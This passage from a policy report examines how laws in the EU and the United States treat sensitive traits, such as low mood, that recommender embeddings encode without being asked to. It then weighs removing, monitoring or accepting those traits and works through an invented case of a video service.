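A mistake here also invalidates the test of what the task needs. In the film service example, poor sleep counted as surplus because, after removal, the probe could barely detect it and recommendations got only slightly worse. If newly trained decision trees could still detect it almost as well as before, the recommender would still encode poor sleep, and the small drop in quality would not show whether the recommender needs that information.

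## What the law asks of deployers

Most duties in privacy law apply to personal data that a company collects or uses deliberately, but some laws also cover traits that a model inferred. European law goes furthest, because the EU's highest court has held that a company's intentions don't decide what counts as sensitive data. American laws depend more on what the company was trying to find out.

### Inferred traits under the GDPR

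The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes information the person did not supply, such as a recorded guess about their health.

Two principles in Article 5 bear on off-task user modelling. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect data for specified purposes and not to process it later in a way incompatible with them. Data minimisation limits the data to what those purposes require. A film service that searches its embeddings for new parents on behalf of a pram maker has a problem with purpose limitation. If its recommender only encodes parenthood, the problem is more likely to be minimisation, because the company has not adopted a new purpose.

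Article 9 of the GDPR is stricter than the general principles. It bans processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, or data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Age, gender, skill and personality are not on the list, so most of the traits researchers have found in narrow systems fall only under the general principles. Article 9 does cover depression, which is health information, and it may cover poor sleep.

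The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2022), read this list broadly in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required a public body to publish officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The court held that Article 9 covers data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, as a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, warned that the ruling could have significant practical consequences.

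In C-252/21 (2023), the court considered how Meta linked people's Facebook accounts to their visits to other websites and apps. It held that Article 9 applies if the data can reveal a sensitive trait, even if the information is incorrect or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. Article 9 can therefore apply to a deployer whose model has learned a sensitive trait by accident. The court also held that a company can justify processing as necessary for a contract only if the processing is objectively indispensable to the service, and it doubted that personalised content was indispensable to a social network. A company therefore can't make processing a trait necessary just by writing personalisation into its terms.

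Case C-446/21 (2024) concerned Maximilian Schrems, a privacy campaigner who saw Facebook advertisements aimed at gay people although he had not put his sexual orientation on his profile. The court held that data minimisation forbids a platform from using all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without a time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. An ad model that compresses someone's entire history into one embedding may use data in both of these ways. Deleting the old logs might not fix this if the embedding still reflected them, though the court did not discuss embeddings.

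On the same day, the court ruled in C-21/23 that a customer's online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even though the customer may be buying for someone else. A sensitive inference therefore doesn't have to be certain. The court set no minimum probability, so it is unclear whether a trait that a probe identifies correctly 60 per cent of the time would qualify.

### Rules for platforms and AI systems

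The Digital Services Act (DSA) adds rules for online platforms. Article 26(3) bans advertisements based on profiling that uses data covered by Article 9 of the GDPR, even if the user has consented. Article 28(2) bans advertisements based on profiling when the platform knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. Both provisions cover only advertising, so a video ranker that encodes its users' health does not breach them.

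Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. Under Article 38, they must offer a version of each recommender that is not based on profiling. This limits what the system uses for people who choose that version, but doesn't by itself require the company to delete their embeddings. Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to mental well-being, and to consider how their recommenders contribute. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study those risks, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. In principle, they could request user embeddings, which an outside audit can't access.

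The EU's AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2025, regardless of whether they comply with data protection law. Article 5 prohibits systems that materially distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also prohibits systems that do so by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, but only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The invented film service that keeps bad sleepers watching until two in the morning might not cause enough harm, and sleeping badly is not obviously a disability or a social situation.

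The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and only by systems that infer emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices. The ban doesn't cover a feed that infers from viewing history that someone is sad. It also doesn't cover a home robot that responds to its owner's expression, although the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and requires professional deployers to tell the people exposed to it. According to the European Parliament's press notice *AI Act* (2026), the simplification that Parliament approved in June keeps the law's main provisions.

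### What the pending EU proposals would change

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, has not changed the GDPR so far. The Commission wanted to establish that data are not necessarily personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected this in the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states would let companies train AI on personal data without consent where they have a legitimate interest, subject to a right to object. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations on the final text can start only after that.

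The Commission's package also contained an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training by accident. A company relying on it would have to remove any sensitive data it identified in the training set or the model. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company would have to stop the data from affecting outputs. The company would not have to run a probe to look for such data.

The Commission published another proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 12 would extend the DSA's advertising bans from platforms to traders in general. Article 13 would ban harmful personalised pricing when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that a consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising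 that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves it out. The act would apply twelve months after entering into force. Neither Parliament nor the member states have taken a position on it.

Neither the DSA nor the proposed act requires companies to process additional personal data to find out who is a minor, and the proposed act extends this to finding out who is vulnerable. The aim is sensible, because a law meant to protect children would otherwise lead companies to collect everyone's age. But it may also give companies a reason not to probe their embeddings for age. Probing may give them the reasonable certainty that triggers the bans, and if they never look, they can say that they did not know.

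### State laws and FTC orders in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state laws differ. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which has applied to companies' processing since April 2026, is among the strictest. A company may collect only the personal data reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service that the consumer requested. For sensitive data, both collection and processing must be "strictly necessary". Maryland has in effect adopted the user's definition of the task, so if a user asked for films, a company can't easily argue that it needs to know about their insomnia to maximise viewing time.

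Maryland defines consumer health data as personal data that a company *uses to identify* someone's physical or mental health status. A health trait that a model has encoded but nobody has read would probably not meet this definition. Washington State's My Health My Data Act has the same weakness. It expressly covers health information that an algorithm infers from other data, but only if the company processes that information to associate or identify a consumer with a health condition.

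California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information if a company draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, "psychological trends" or abilities. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people who request their data are entitled to see these inferences, including those the company generated internally. Since 2025 the law has also specified that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems that can output it. This makes it harder to argue that an embedding isn't personal information because it is only numbers. But people's right to limit the use of their sensitive information doesn't apply when a company processes that information for purposes other than inferring characteristics about them, which again favours companies that haven't checked what their systems infer.

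California's new rules on automated decisions will matter less for recommenders, because they apply to significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare and expressly exclude advertising. Companies that use automated technology to make such decisions must comply from January 2027. The accompanying rules on risk assessments, described below, cover more of the systems discussed here.

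The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can order a company to delete models as well as data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had used Facebook data to predict voters' personalities, to delete any algorithms derived from that data. In 2021 it ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models trained on users' pictures, and in 2023 it required Ring, which makes home cameras, to delete models derived from videos that Ring's staff had reviewed unlawfully. The FTC also acted against the data broker Gravy Analytics, alleging that it had unfairly sold inferences about people's health, politics and religion drawn from their movements.

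These orders show that deletion can extend to whatever a model has learned. But the FTC objected in each case to how a company had obtained, used or sold data, and none of the cases was based on a trait that a model had encoded without the company's knowledge.

### Is an unread trait personal data?

A recommender's embeddings might contain enough information to train a probe to identify depressed users, even if nobody has done so. None of the CJEU rulings above concerned an embedding, so it is an open question how the law treats a trait that could be inferred from one but hasn't been.

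The embedding itself is much easier to classify. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, discusses a similar case in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation. An advertising company receives pseudonyms derived from people's devices, but no names, and uses the pseudonyms to choose each person's ads. The EDPB considers these people identifiable because identifying someone means distinguishing them from others so that one can treat them differently. A recommender that keeps an embedding for each account does this. Storage counts as processing under the GDPR, so the company running the recommender is processing personal data even if it never examines the embeddings.

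It is harder to say whether the company is also processing data about depression. The best argument for saying so relies on C-252/21, where the court treated the company's aim as irrelevant. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which concerns AI models, supports this view by explaining that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and that personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. The draft guidelines add that information can relate to someone even if showing this takes further processing. They also caution against relying on a lack of motivation to identify people, since motives change and identification can happen by accident.

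The guidelines include a test that a company could adapt. The test is to produce the data twice, once with a person's records and once without, and check whether the inference about that person still works without them. If it does, it rests on knowledge of the population, not the person's own data. In the EDPB's example, "green is a popular colour" lets someone guess that Connor likes green, but it isn't personal data about Connor. A probe for depression would fail this test for most users, because without someone's viewing history it could offer only the average rate. The probe is built from volunteers' data, but its prediction about a user depends on that user's own embedding.

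The main argument against counting the unread trait is that if data become sensitive whenever someone could infer a sensitive trait from them, nearly every record of behaviour is sensitive, including the plain list of films that went into the embedding. The cases also involved much simpler inferences. Anyone could draw a conclusion from a partner's name, and the websites in the Meta case were themselves about sensitive subjects, while reading depression from an embedding requires labelled data from volunteers and a trained probe. The GDPR defines profiling as using data to *evaluate* something about a person, and nobody here has evaluated depression. Guidance from Britain's data protection regulator has similarly made the status of a possible inference depend on how certain it is and whether the organisation is drawing it deliberately. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel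 to the Referee* (2026) criticises European enforcement more generally for resisting the idea that "personal data" has meaningful limits.

The EDPB's guidance also does not settle when an embedding that is already personal data becomes *sensitive* data. Its draft guidelines address whether data are anonymous, and its 2024 opinion mainly concerns people whose data trained a model.

Whether Article 9 applies probably depends on what happens to the trait. Once someone has run the probe and recorded its result, the company holds personal data about depression, even if the result is wrong. If nobody has read the trait but the system uses it, the case for applying Article 9 is nearly as strong, because the EDPB accepts that information can relate to a person through its effect on how others treat them. It is less certain that Article 9 applies if the trait is encoded but neither read nor used.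 Data minimisation still applies to the embedding as a whole, though, and a company that could read the trait easily and reliably would be unwise to count on a court treating it as absent.

The CJEU held in C-252/21 that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the Article 9 ban covers the whole set. The EDPB's draft guidelines apply this to any mixed dataset whose parts a company can't process separately. An embedding mixes data thoroughly, so one sensitive trait could bring the whole embedding under Article 9 unless the company can remove that trait.

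### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue that European law does little to protect people from the conclusions companies draw about them. They cite a 2014 ruling in which the CJEU held that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not itself personal data, although it contained personal data. People can correct the facts a company holds about them, but they have much less power over what it infers from those facts.

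"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes a new right covering high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are statistically reliable. People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable. For example, an insurer that wanted to infer depression from viewing habits would have to justify using them for this purpose and show that its model is accurate.

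One objection is that such explanations would expose trade secrets, a conflict that Wachter and Mittelstadt discuss. The CJEU later weakened this objection in C-203/22 (2025), a case about a woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles applied, and that a regulator or court should weigh any claim of secrecy. Another objection is that "acceptable" is vague and would leave regulators to decide which conclusions a business may draw. A third is that the GDPR already requires processing to be fair and data to be accurate, so better enforcement might achieve much of the same result. Later rulings on sensitive inferences have strengthened this third objection, though they do little about inferences of personality or debt.

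The right is still a proposal, and it doesn't suit unread traits well, because a company can't justify in advance an inference that nobody has thought of drawing. The right would apply if someone later decided to read the trait and act on it, which is probably when people most need protection.

### What to document

The laws that apply to narrow systems require several kinds of record.

| Law | What the deployer must record | How it bears on inferred traits |
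|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 30 | The purposes of processing and the categories of people and data | Covers traits the company infers deliberately |
| GDPR, Article 35 | For high-risk processing, its necessity, the risks and the safeguards | Should cover any surplus trait the company knows of |
| DSA, Article 34 | For the largest platforms, a yearly assessment of systemic risks | Includes how recommenders contribute to those risks |
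| Maryland | An assessment of each high-risk activity, including each algorithm used | Covers targeted advertising, sensitive data and some profiling |
| California | A risk assessment for selling or sharing data, processing sensitive data and some automated processing | For activities already under way in 2026, due by the end of 2027 |

A company that claims its embeddings or model are anonymous needs further evidence. Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, regulators should check that nobody could extract personal data about the people in the training set by reasonable means. The draft guidelines call for the company to record how it anonymised the data and tested the result, and to keep those records after the work is finished. A report of failed attacks that describes the attackers and sample sizes would serve this purpose.

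None of these laws requires a deployer to search a model for traits it wasn't trained to learn. The risk assessments under the GDPR and the DSA come closest. Neither law mentions probes or lists traits to test for, but a regulator could argue that a company can't assess a recommender's risks without checking for traits that recommenders are known to encode, such as age and gender. The argument would be weaker for mood and personality, because there is little evidence that recommenders encode them.

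Data protection law can also make a voluntary search harder. To test whether its system has learned to infer depression, a company needs to know which of its users are depressed, and Article 9 of the GDPR will usually require their explicit consent. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Commission has proposed replacing this provision with a new Article 4a, according to the law firm White & Case (2026). An exception for bias would not clearly cover a company checking whether its recommender has learned too much about all users equally.

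## Choosing whether to monitor, limit or accept

A deployer that finds its system has learned a user trait the task doesn't need can try to remove it, keep it and regularly check how the system uses it, or decide that it doesn't matter. Regulators, lawyers and researchers have argued for each option, but few of them were writing about traits hidden in embeddings, so some of their arguments apply only loosely here.

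### The case for limiting

In December 2024 the members of the FTC disagreed about Mobilewalla, a data broker that had gathered people's locations, partly from online advertising auctions, and sold lists of people grouped by traits such as pregnancy, churchgoing and union organising. One client had used the data to trace two years of journeys by people connected with a private lawsuit, including any visits to federal law enforcement offices. *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2024) argues that selling the lists was unfair, and so was keeping sensitive location data indefinitely. Khan also argues that asking for consent doesn't solve the problem, because most people don't know that Mobilewalla holds their data, and many disclosures are too broad for consent to be meaningful.

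The same reasoning applies to an embedding from which someone could infer a pregnancy. A thief can copy it, a court can order the company to hand it over, and a new owner can put it to a new use, whatever the company intended when it trained the model. Users can't have consented to an inference that the company itself doesn't know about. The people Bell and colleagues interviewed about home robots expected tangible privacy controls, and they wanted the robot to ask permission each time it used a child's data.

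The company usually keeps the raw logs as well as the embeddings, and anyone who obtained the logs could infer much the same traits. Removing information about pregnancy from the embeddings therefore protects users mainly when the embeddings reach more people than the logs do, for example because the company shares them with partners, or when the company deletes the logs.

### The case for accepting

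The *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) supported most of the FTC's case against Mobilewalla but objected to the charge about sensitive categories. On this view, the FTC Act restricts how a company obtains and sells data, but not what it concludes from data it obtained lawfully. A private investigator who sees someone walk into a hospital may conclude that the person is ill and sell that conclusion to a client. Other laws can still ban particular uses, such as hiring based on race.

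Ferguson also doubts that anyone can draw up a principled list of sensitive traits. The FTC's list included attending a political protest, which is a public act, and left out gun ownership, which many Americans consider private.

This position is stricter than it first appears, because Ferguson would require the same consent for conclusions as for the data behind them. A company would struggle to get consent for a trait that its model had learned without anyone noticing.

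In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) argues that nobody can tell how to regulate data just by looking at it, and that privacy law should respond to harm and risk. This supports rules about conduct over rules about a model's internal numbers. But Solove counts the risks of collecting and transferring data as well as using it, so by this reasoning a company isn't excused for storing a dangerous trait just because it leaves the trait unused.

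Song and Shmatikov reach a similar position from the technical side. They suspect that overlearning is unavoidable for some tasks, and conclude that regulators should focus on how companies use models. Their results on removal only partly support the suspicion that overlearning is unavoidable.

Companies can also argue that user models make their services useful. Google's personas, as Wang and colleagues describe them, also include suggested new topics, partly to keep the recommender from repeating what a person already watches, so a richer user model can widen a feed. The measured gain in watch time was tiny, but the system was already personalised. Acceptance also looks reasonable where traits are only weakly encoded, as in the Amazon study of film recommenders.

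However, rules about conduct work only if somebody notices the conduct. A user who gets slightly more sad videos because of a hidden estimate of their mood has no reason to complain, so accepting such estimates safely requires some monitoring.

### The case for monitoring

Carroll and colleagues (2023) conclude that nobody can rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it. They think precautions are probably justified, and they recommend audits and more democratic control of these systems alongside technical work. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) gives a formal account of how inferred sensitive traits could play a part in such manipulation.

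Monitoring also fits the evidence that removal often fails against attackers the method was not designed to resist. A trait that does not affect the system's output today may start to do so after the next retraining, and only repeated testing would reveal the change.

Users could do some of the monitoring themselves. Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *Dashboards for AI*, propose that chatbots display what they have inferred about the user. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes TalkTuner, their prototype, which lets people move sliders for demographic traits and see how a chatbot's answers change. A video feed could offer a similar display. But Viégas and Wattenberg accept that some readings may be better left off the display. For example, an accurate estimate of a programmer's skill might insult them. Someone who is depressed might find it even worse to learn that a video app had inferred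 their depression. Displaying a trait also means that the system reads it continuously, even if nobody had read it before.

### The labels an audit needs

A test for depression needs people labelled as depressed or not, so the audit creates a file of sensitive facts that the company may not have had before. It also creates a probe that anyone with access to the embeddings can run on every user to detect depression. Deleting the labels afterwards is not enough unless the tester also deletes the probe or restricts access to it. Removing the trait from the embeddings doesn't avoid this problem, because a formula like LEACE contains the direction along which the trait lies.

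The European Union has tried to address this problem in bias testing by adding Article 4a to the AI Act. The article lets companies use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must not share the data with other parties, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. Mondaq reports that Europe's data protection authorities supported the proposal's aim but warned against lowering the protection of personal data. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with eight other rights groups, objects that the exception will make sensitive data a normal part of building AI. It adds that replacing names with codes gives little protection, because AI tools can often identify people from the remaining details.

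A company can reduce the risk by testing only volunteers. At LinkedIn, about 6 per cent of American members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that this sample was too small and too unrepresentative for general use. Statistical corrections gave the right direction of bias but did not reliably estimate its size. Such flaws matter much more for estimating how many users a probe could correctly identify than for showing that a trait is readable, which requires only success on new volunteers. This is especially true for depression, because people who feel worst may be the least likely to fill in a questionnaire.

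A company can also let a trusted outsider hold the labels. Osoba and colleagues describe how Airbnb uses an outside organisation to measure whether bookings succeed less often for some groups, and how Meta relies on outsiders in a similar system for ads. The company then learns less about individuals, but one more organisation holds sensitive data and can lose it. A European company relying on Article 4a apparently can't use this arrangement, because of the ban on access by other parties. It would need another legal basis, such as the volunteers' explicit consent.

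LinkedIn chose encrypted testing within the company. One team estimates the probability that each member belongs to each of six racial or ethnic groups, using census figures for surnames and places and some of the survey answers. Another team holds the results of the ranking system and sends them in encrypted form. The first team adds up the results without being able to read them, giving each person a weight, and the second team decrypts only the totals. For one group, the average result is

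Σ *pᵢyᵢ* / Σ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability that person *i* belongs to the group and *yᵢ* is that person's result. Neither team sees a person's identity, estimated race and ranking result together, and the system deletes individual records after each run.

Using probabilities blurs the difference between groups. Suppose three people have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of belonging to a group, and results of 1, 1 and 0. The group's average is 1.4 / 1.5, or 0.93, and the average for everyone else is 0.6 / 1.5, or 0.40. The second person counts equally towards both averages. If most people's names and addresses revealed as little as that person's, the two averages would be nearly the same even if the system treated the groups very differently.

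LinkedIn also adds noise to the survey answers. For a trait with two equally common values, a tester might swap one answer in four at random, so that nobody can be sure of anyone's true answer. This makes any difference between the groups appear half as large. The tester can correct for this by doubling the measured difference, but that also doubles the margin of error, so the test needs four times as many people to be as precise.

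Osoba and colleagues found little sign of bias in the two ranking systems they tested. But checking the encrypted software cost at least ten times as much as checking ordinary software, and local privacy laws forced them to leave out members in some American states. In one test, ranking quality for every group was below 80 per cent of the figure for the full test data. This could not happen if the groups together made up the same population as the full data, so the test had evidently covered an unusual part of that population.

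A test for mood would need labels from a questionnaire, because no census table links surnames to depression. The encrypted arithmetic could still help, because the average embedding of people in a low mood is also a weighted sum. Two teams could calculate how that average differs from everyone else's without either team seeing both a person's mood and their embedding. LinkedIn used its system only to compare results between groups, so this use is a suggestion.

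A platform could also let an outside auditor test artificial records that imitate its behaviour, as *P2NIA* (2025) proposes. This protects real users, but the auditor has to trust the platform to produce faithful records. Records designed to reproduce the system's known behaviour may also leave out a trait that nobody knew about.

### Knowing traits to prevent discrimination

The fairness argument for collecting this data is that a company can't tell whether it treats groups equally if it doesn't know who belongs to them. The title of *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) summarizes this argument. Osoba and colleagues agree that giving up measurement would leave serious bias undetected, but they warn that any misuse of the data would do the most harm to the people it is meant to protect.

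Recommendations can differ between groups even without a learned user model, so a company that removes a trait from its model still needs to measure those differences. For example, a company that has removed gender from its embeddings still needs to know some users' gender to check the results.

This is a good argument for letting a testing team know the traits of a sample of people, but a much weaker one for letting the recommender encode everyone's traits. Correcting an unfair result does sometimes require an estimate for each user, for example if a service wants to protect teenagers who have given a false age. The company should then build that estimate openly, state its purpose and test its accuracy. Age information that the recommender picked up as a by-product of training is a poor substitute, because nobody has checked which users it gets wrong.

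### Three questions for the deployer

A deployer can choose a policy by asking whether the system encodes more about the trait than its task needs, whether it uses the trait, and whether that use, or someone else extracting the trait from the system, could harm anyone. How much the task needs the trait determines how much removing it would reduce the system's performance. The trait can already be causing harm through the system's behaviour only if the system uses it.

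The deployer can usually save effort by considering harm before running any probes. One can imagine almost any trait harming someone, and Ferguson is right that lists of sensitive traits tend to be arbitrary. The deployer should therefore write down specifically how a trait could cause harm, including who would read or use it, what they would do and who would suffer. If nobody can describe a plausible way, the trait is acceptable even if the task doesn't need it.

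| Encoded beyond need? | Used? | Route to harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Either | None plausible | Accept |
| Either | No | Only if the system starts to use the trait | Test periodically |
| No | Either | Someone else reads the trait | Restrict access and test periodically |
| Yes | Either | Someone else reads the trait | Remove it, and restrict access until removal passes its tests |
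| Yes | Yes | The system's present use | Remove it, or withdraw the system if removal fails |
| No | Yes | The system's present use | Change the objective, or withdraw the system |

If more than one row applies, the deployer should follow the strictest. In the last row, the system can't do its job well without harming people, so the job itself is the problem. If removing a trait fails and the only danger is that the trait could be exposed, the deployer can keep access restricted and continue testing.

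### A video service finds a signal of low mood

All the figures in this case are invented. A video service wants people to be glad they watched what it recommended, and will accept a relative loss of 1 per cent on that measure. Six thousand volunteers give explicit consent and answer a questionnaire about their mood on the day the service computes their embeddings. A fifth of them score as having a depressed mood.

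The tester trains probes on 4,000 volunteers and tests them on the other 2,000. Scores for predicting mood use the ranking measure on which 0.5 is chance. The service then removes the signal, and the tester trains several kinds of new attackers and reports the best one.

| Invented figures | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Mood read from people's ratings alone | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Mood read from ratings and embedding | 0.70 | 0.60 |
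| Videos people were glad they watched | 71.0% | 70.7% |
| Minutes watched per evening | 64.0 | 63.6 |

Without the signal, the number of videos people are glad of falls by 0.4 per cent in relative terms, and watch time falls by 0.6 per cent. Both losses are within the limit, even allowing for a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points. The signal is therefore surplus for both the company's purpose and a more commercial one.

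A probe with a score of 0.70 is not very accurate for individuals. At one setting, it catches 58 per cent of people in a low mood and wrongly flags 30 per cent of everyone else. If 200 of 1,000 users are in a low mood, that means 116 correct flags and 240 false ones, so two thirds of those flagged are not in a low mood. An advertiser of gambling apps might still pay for the list, since a flagged person is 1.6 times as likely as the average user to be in a low mood. An employer who saw the list could harm anyone on it, including the people flagged wrongly.

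To find out whether the system uses the signal, the tester replays saved requests and lowers the signal for people in a low mood. The share of sad videos in their recommendations falls from 14 to 9 per cent, while equally large changes in random directions move the share by at most one percentage point, so the system does use the signal.

A six-week trial then lowers the signal for half of the 1,200 volunteers in a low mood. In that half, 62 per cent say they are glad about how they spent their evenings, compared with 61 per cent of the others. The margin of error on the difference is about 5.5 points, so the trial rules out a large harm but not a small one. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 4,500 people in each half.

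The service should remove the trait without waiting to settle that question, because the task doesn't need it and exposing it could clearly harm people. In the meantime, the service stops sending embeddings to partners and limits access to a few named engineers. If its yearly revenue is €100 million and proportional to viewing time, removal costs about €625,000 a year. Paying volunteers €15 each adds €90,000 per panel.

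The company's safety team objects that the signal could help it show fewer videos about self-harm to vulnerable people. But the probe misses 42 per cent of people in a low mood, and showing everyone fewer of these videos would protect those people too. If the team still wants protection based on mood, it should ask users to opt in and build a separate model for that purpose.

If a set of decision trees had still scored 0.69 after the removal, the service would have had to keep its access restrictions and test the system every three months. If the trial had also shown that people in a low mood were worse off, the service would have had to withdraw the ranker and go back to a simpler one until it could train a replacement.

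### When to test again

The service retrains its ranker every month and can't question 6,000 people each time. If the ranker computes each embedding from a person's recent viewing, the tester can save the volunteers' viewing histories with their mood on that day, then run the same histories through every new version, because the mood labels still match the histories. If the ranker stores its embeddings in a table instead, the tester needs fresh answers for each version. Reusing the data also means keeping health data for longer, so the volunteers have to agree to that. The service should replace the panel after a year because viewing habits change.

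Some events call for a retest before the next scheduled one. Retraining can bring the signal back, so the tester should repeat the attacks and the replayed requests. The service has to repeat the whole procedure when it adds a new source of data, such as heart rates from a watch. It also has to do so when it adopts a new objective, such as maximising visits over the following week, because that can change whether the task needs the trait. Sharing embeddings with a new partner or opening the service to teenagers creates new routes to harm, even if the model stays the same. A newly published, stronger attack is a reason to check whether an earlier removal still holds.

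### Who should do the testing

The deployer is in the best position to test, because it has the embeddings, can change them and can check every version before release. It also has the most to lose from a bad result. Carroll and colleagues point out that outsiders need a platform's permission to study its effects on people properly, and that platforms rarely give it because the findings could damage their reputation. A deployer may avoid testing its own system for the same reason.

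An outside auditor has less reason than the company to avoid bad news and can recruit volunteers whose answers the company never sees. The company would send the auditor only those volunteers' embeddings, and the auditor would return only scores. This is safer for the volunteers, but the company would lack the labels it needs to remove any unneeded information the test finds. The volunteers should therefore decide in advance whether the company may have those labels in that case.

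A company can also prepare for a test it knows about. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) considers auditors who publish how they will check a recommender's treatment of a group such as minors. It groups different versions of the same content, such as a hateful post and its paraphrases, so that a platform can't improve its score just by swapping one wording for another. An auditor of embeddings can publish the traits it will test for and the pass mark but keep the choice of attackers secret. If a company knew that the attacker would be a neural network, it could pass by using the removal method that fooled a neural network but not decision trees.

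A regulator could hardly probe every version of every recommender, so it is better placed to decide which definition of the task counts, how much lost performance a company has to tolerate, and when a company must give an auditor access it would otherwise refuse. Article 4a permits tests for bias in systems that are not high-risk but does not require them. A sensible division of the work would have the deployer test every version, an auditor repeat the tests each year and after any change of objective, and the regulator inspect the records. The regulator could also encourage companies to look for learned traits by promising more lenient treatment to those that find and report them on their own.
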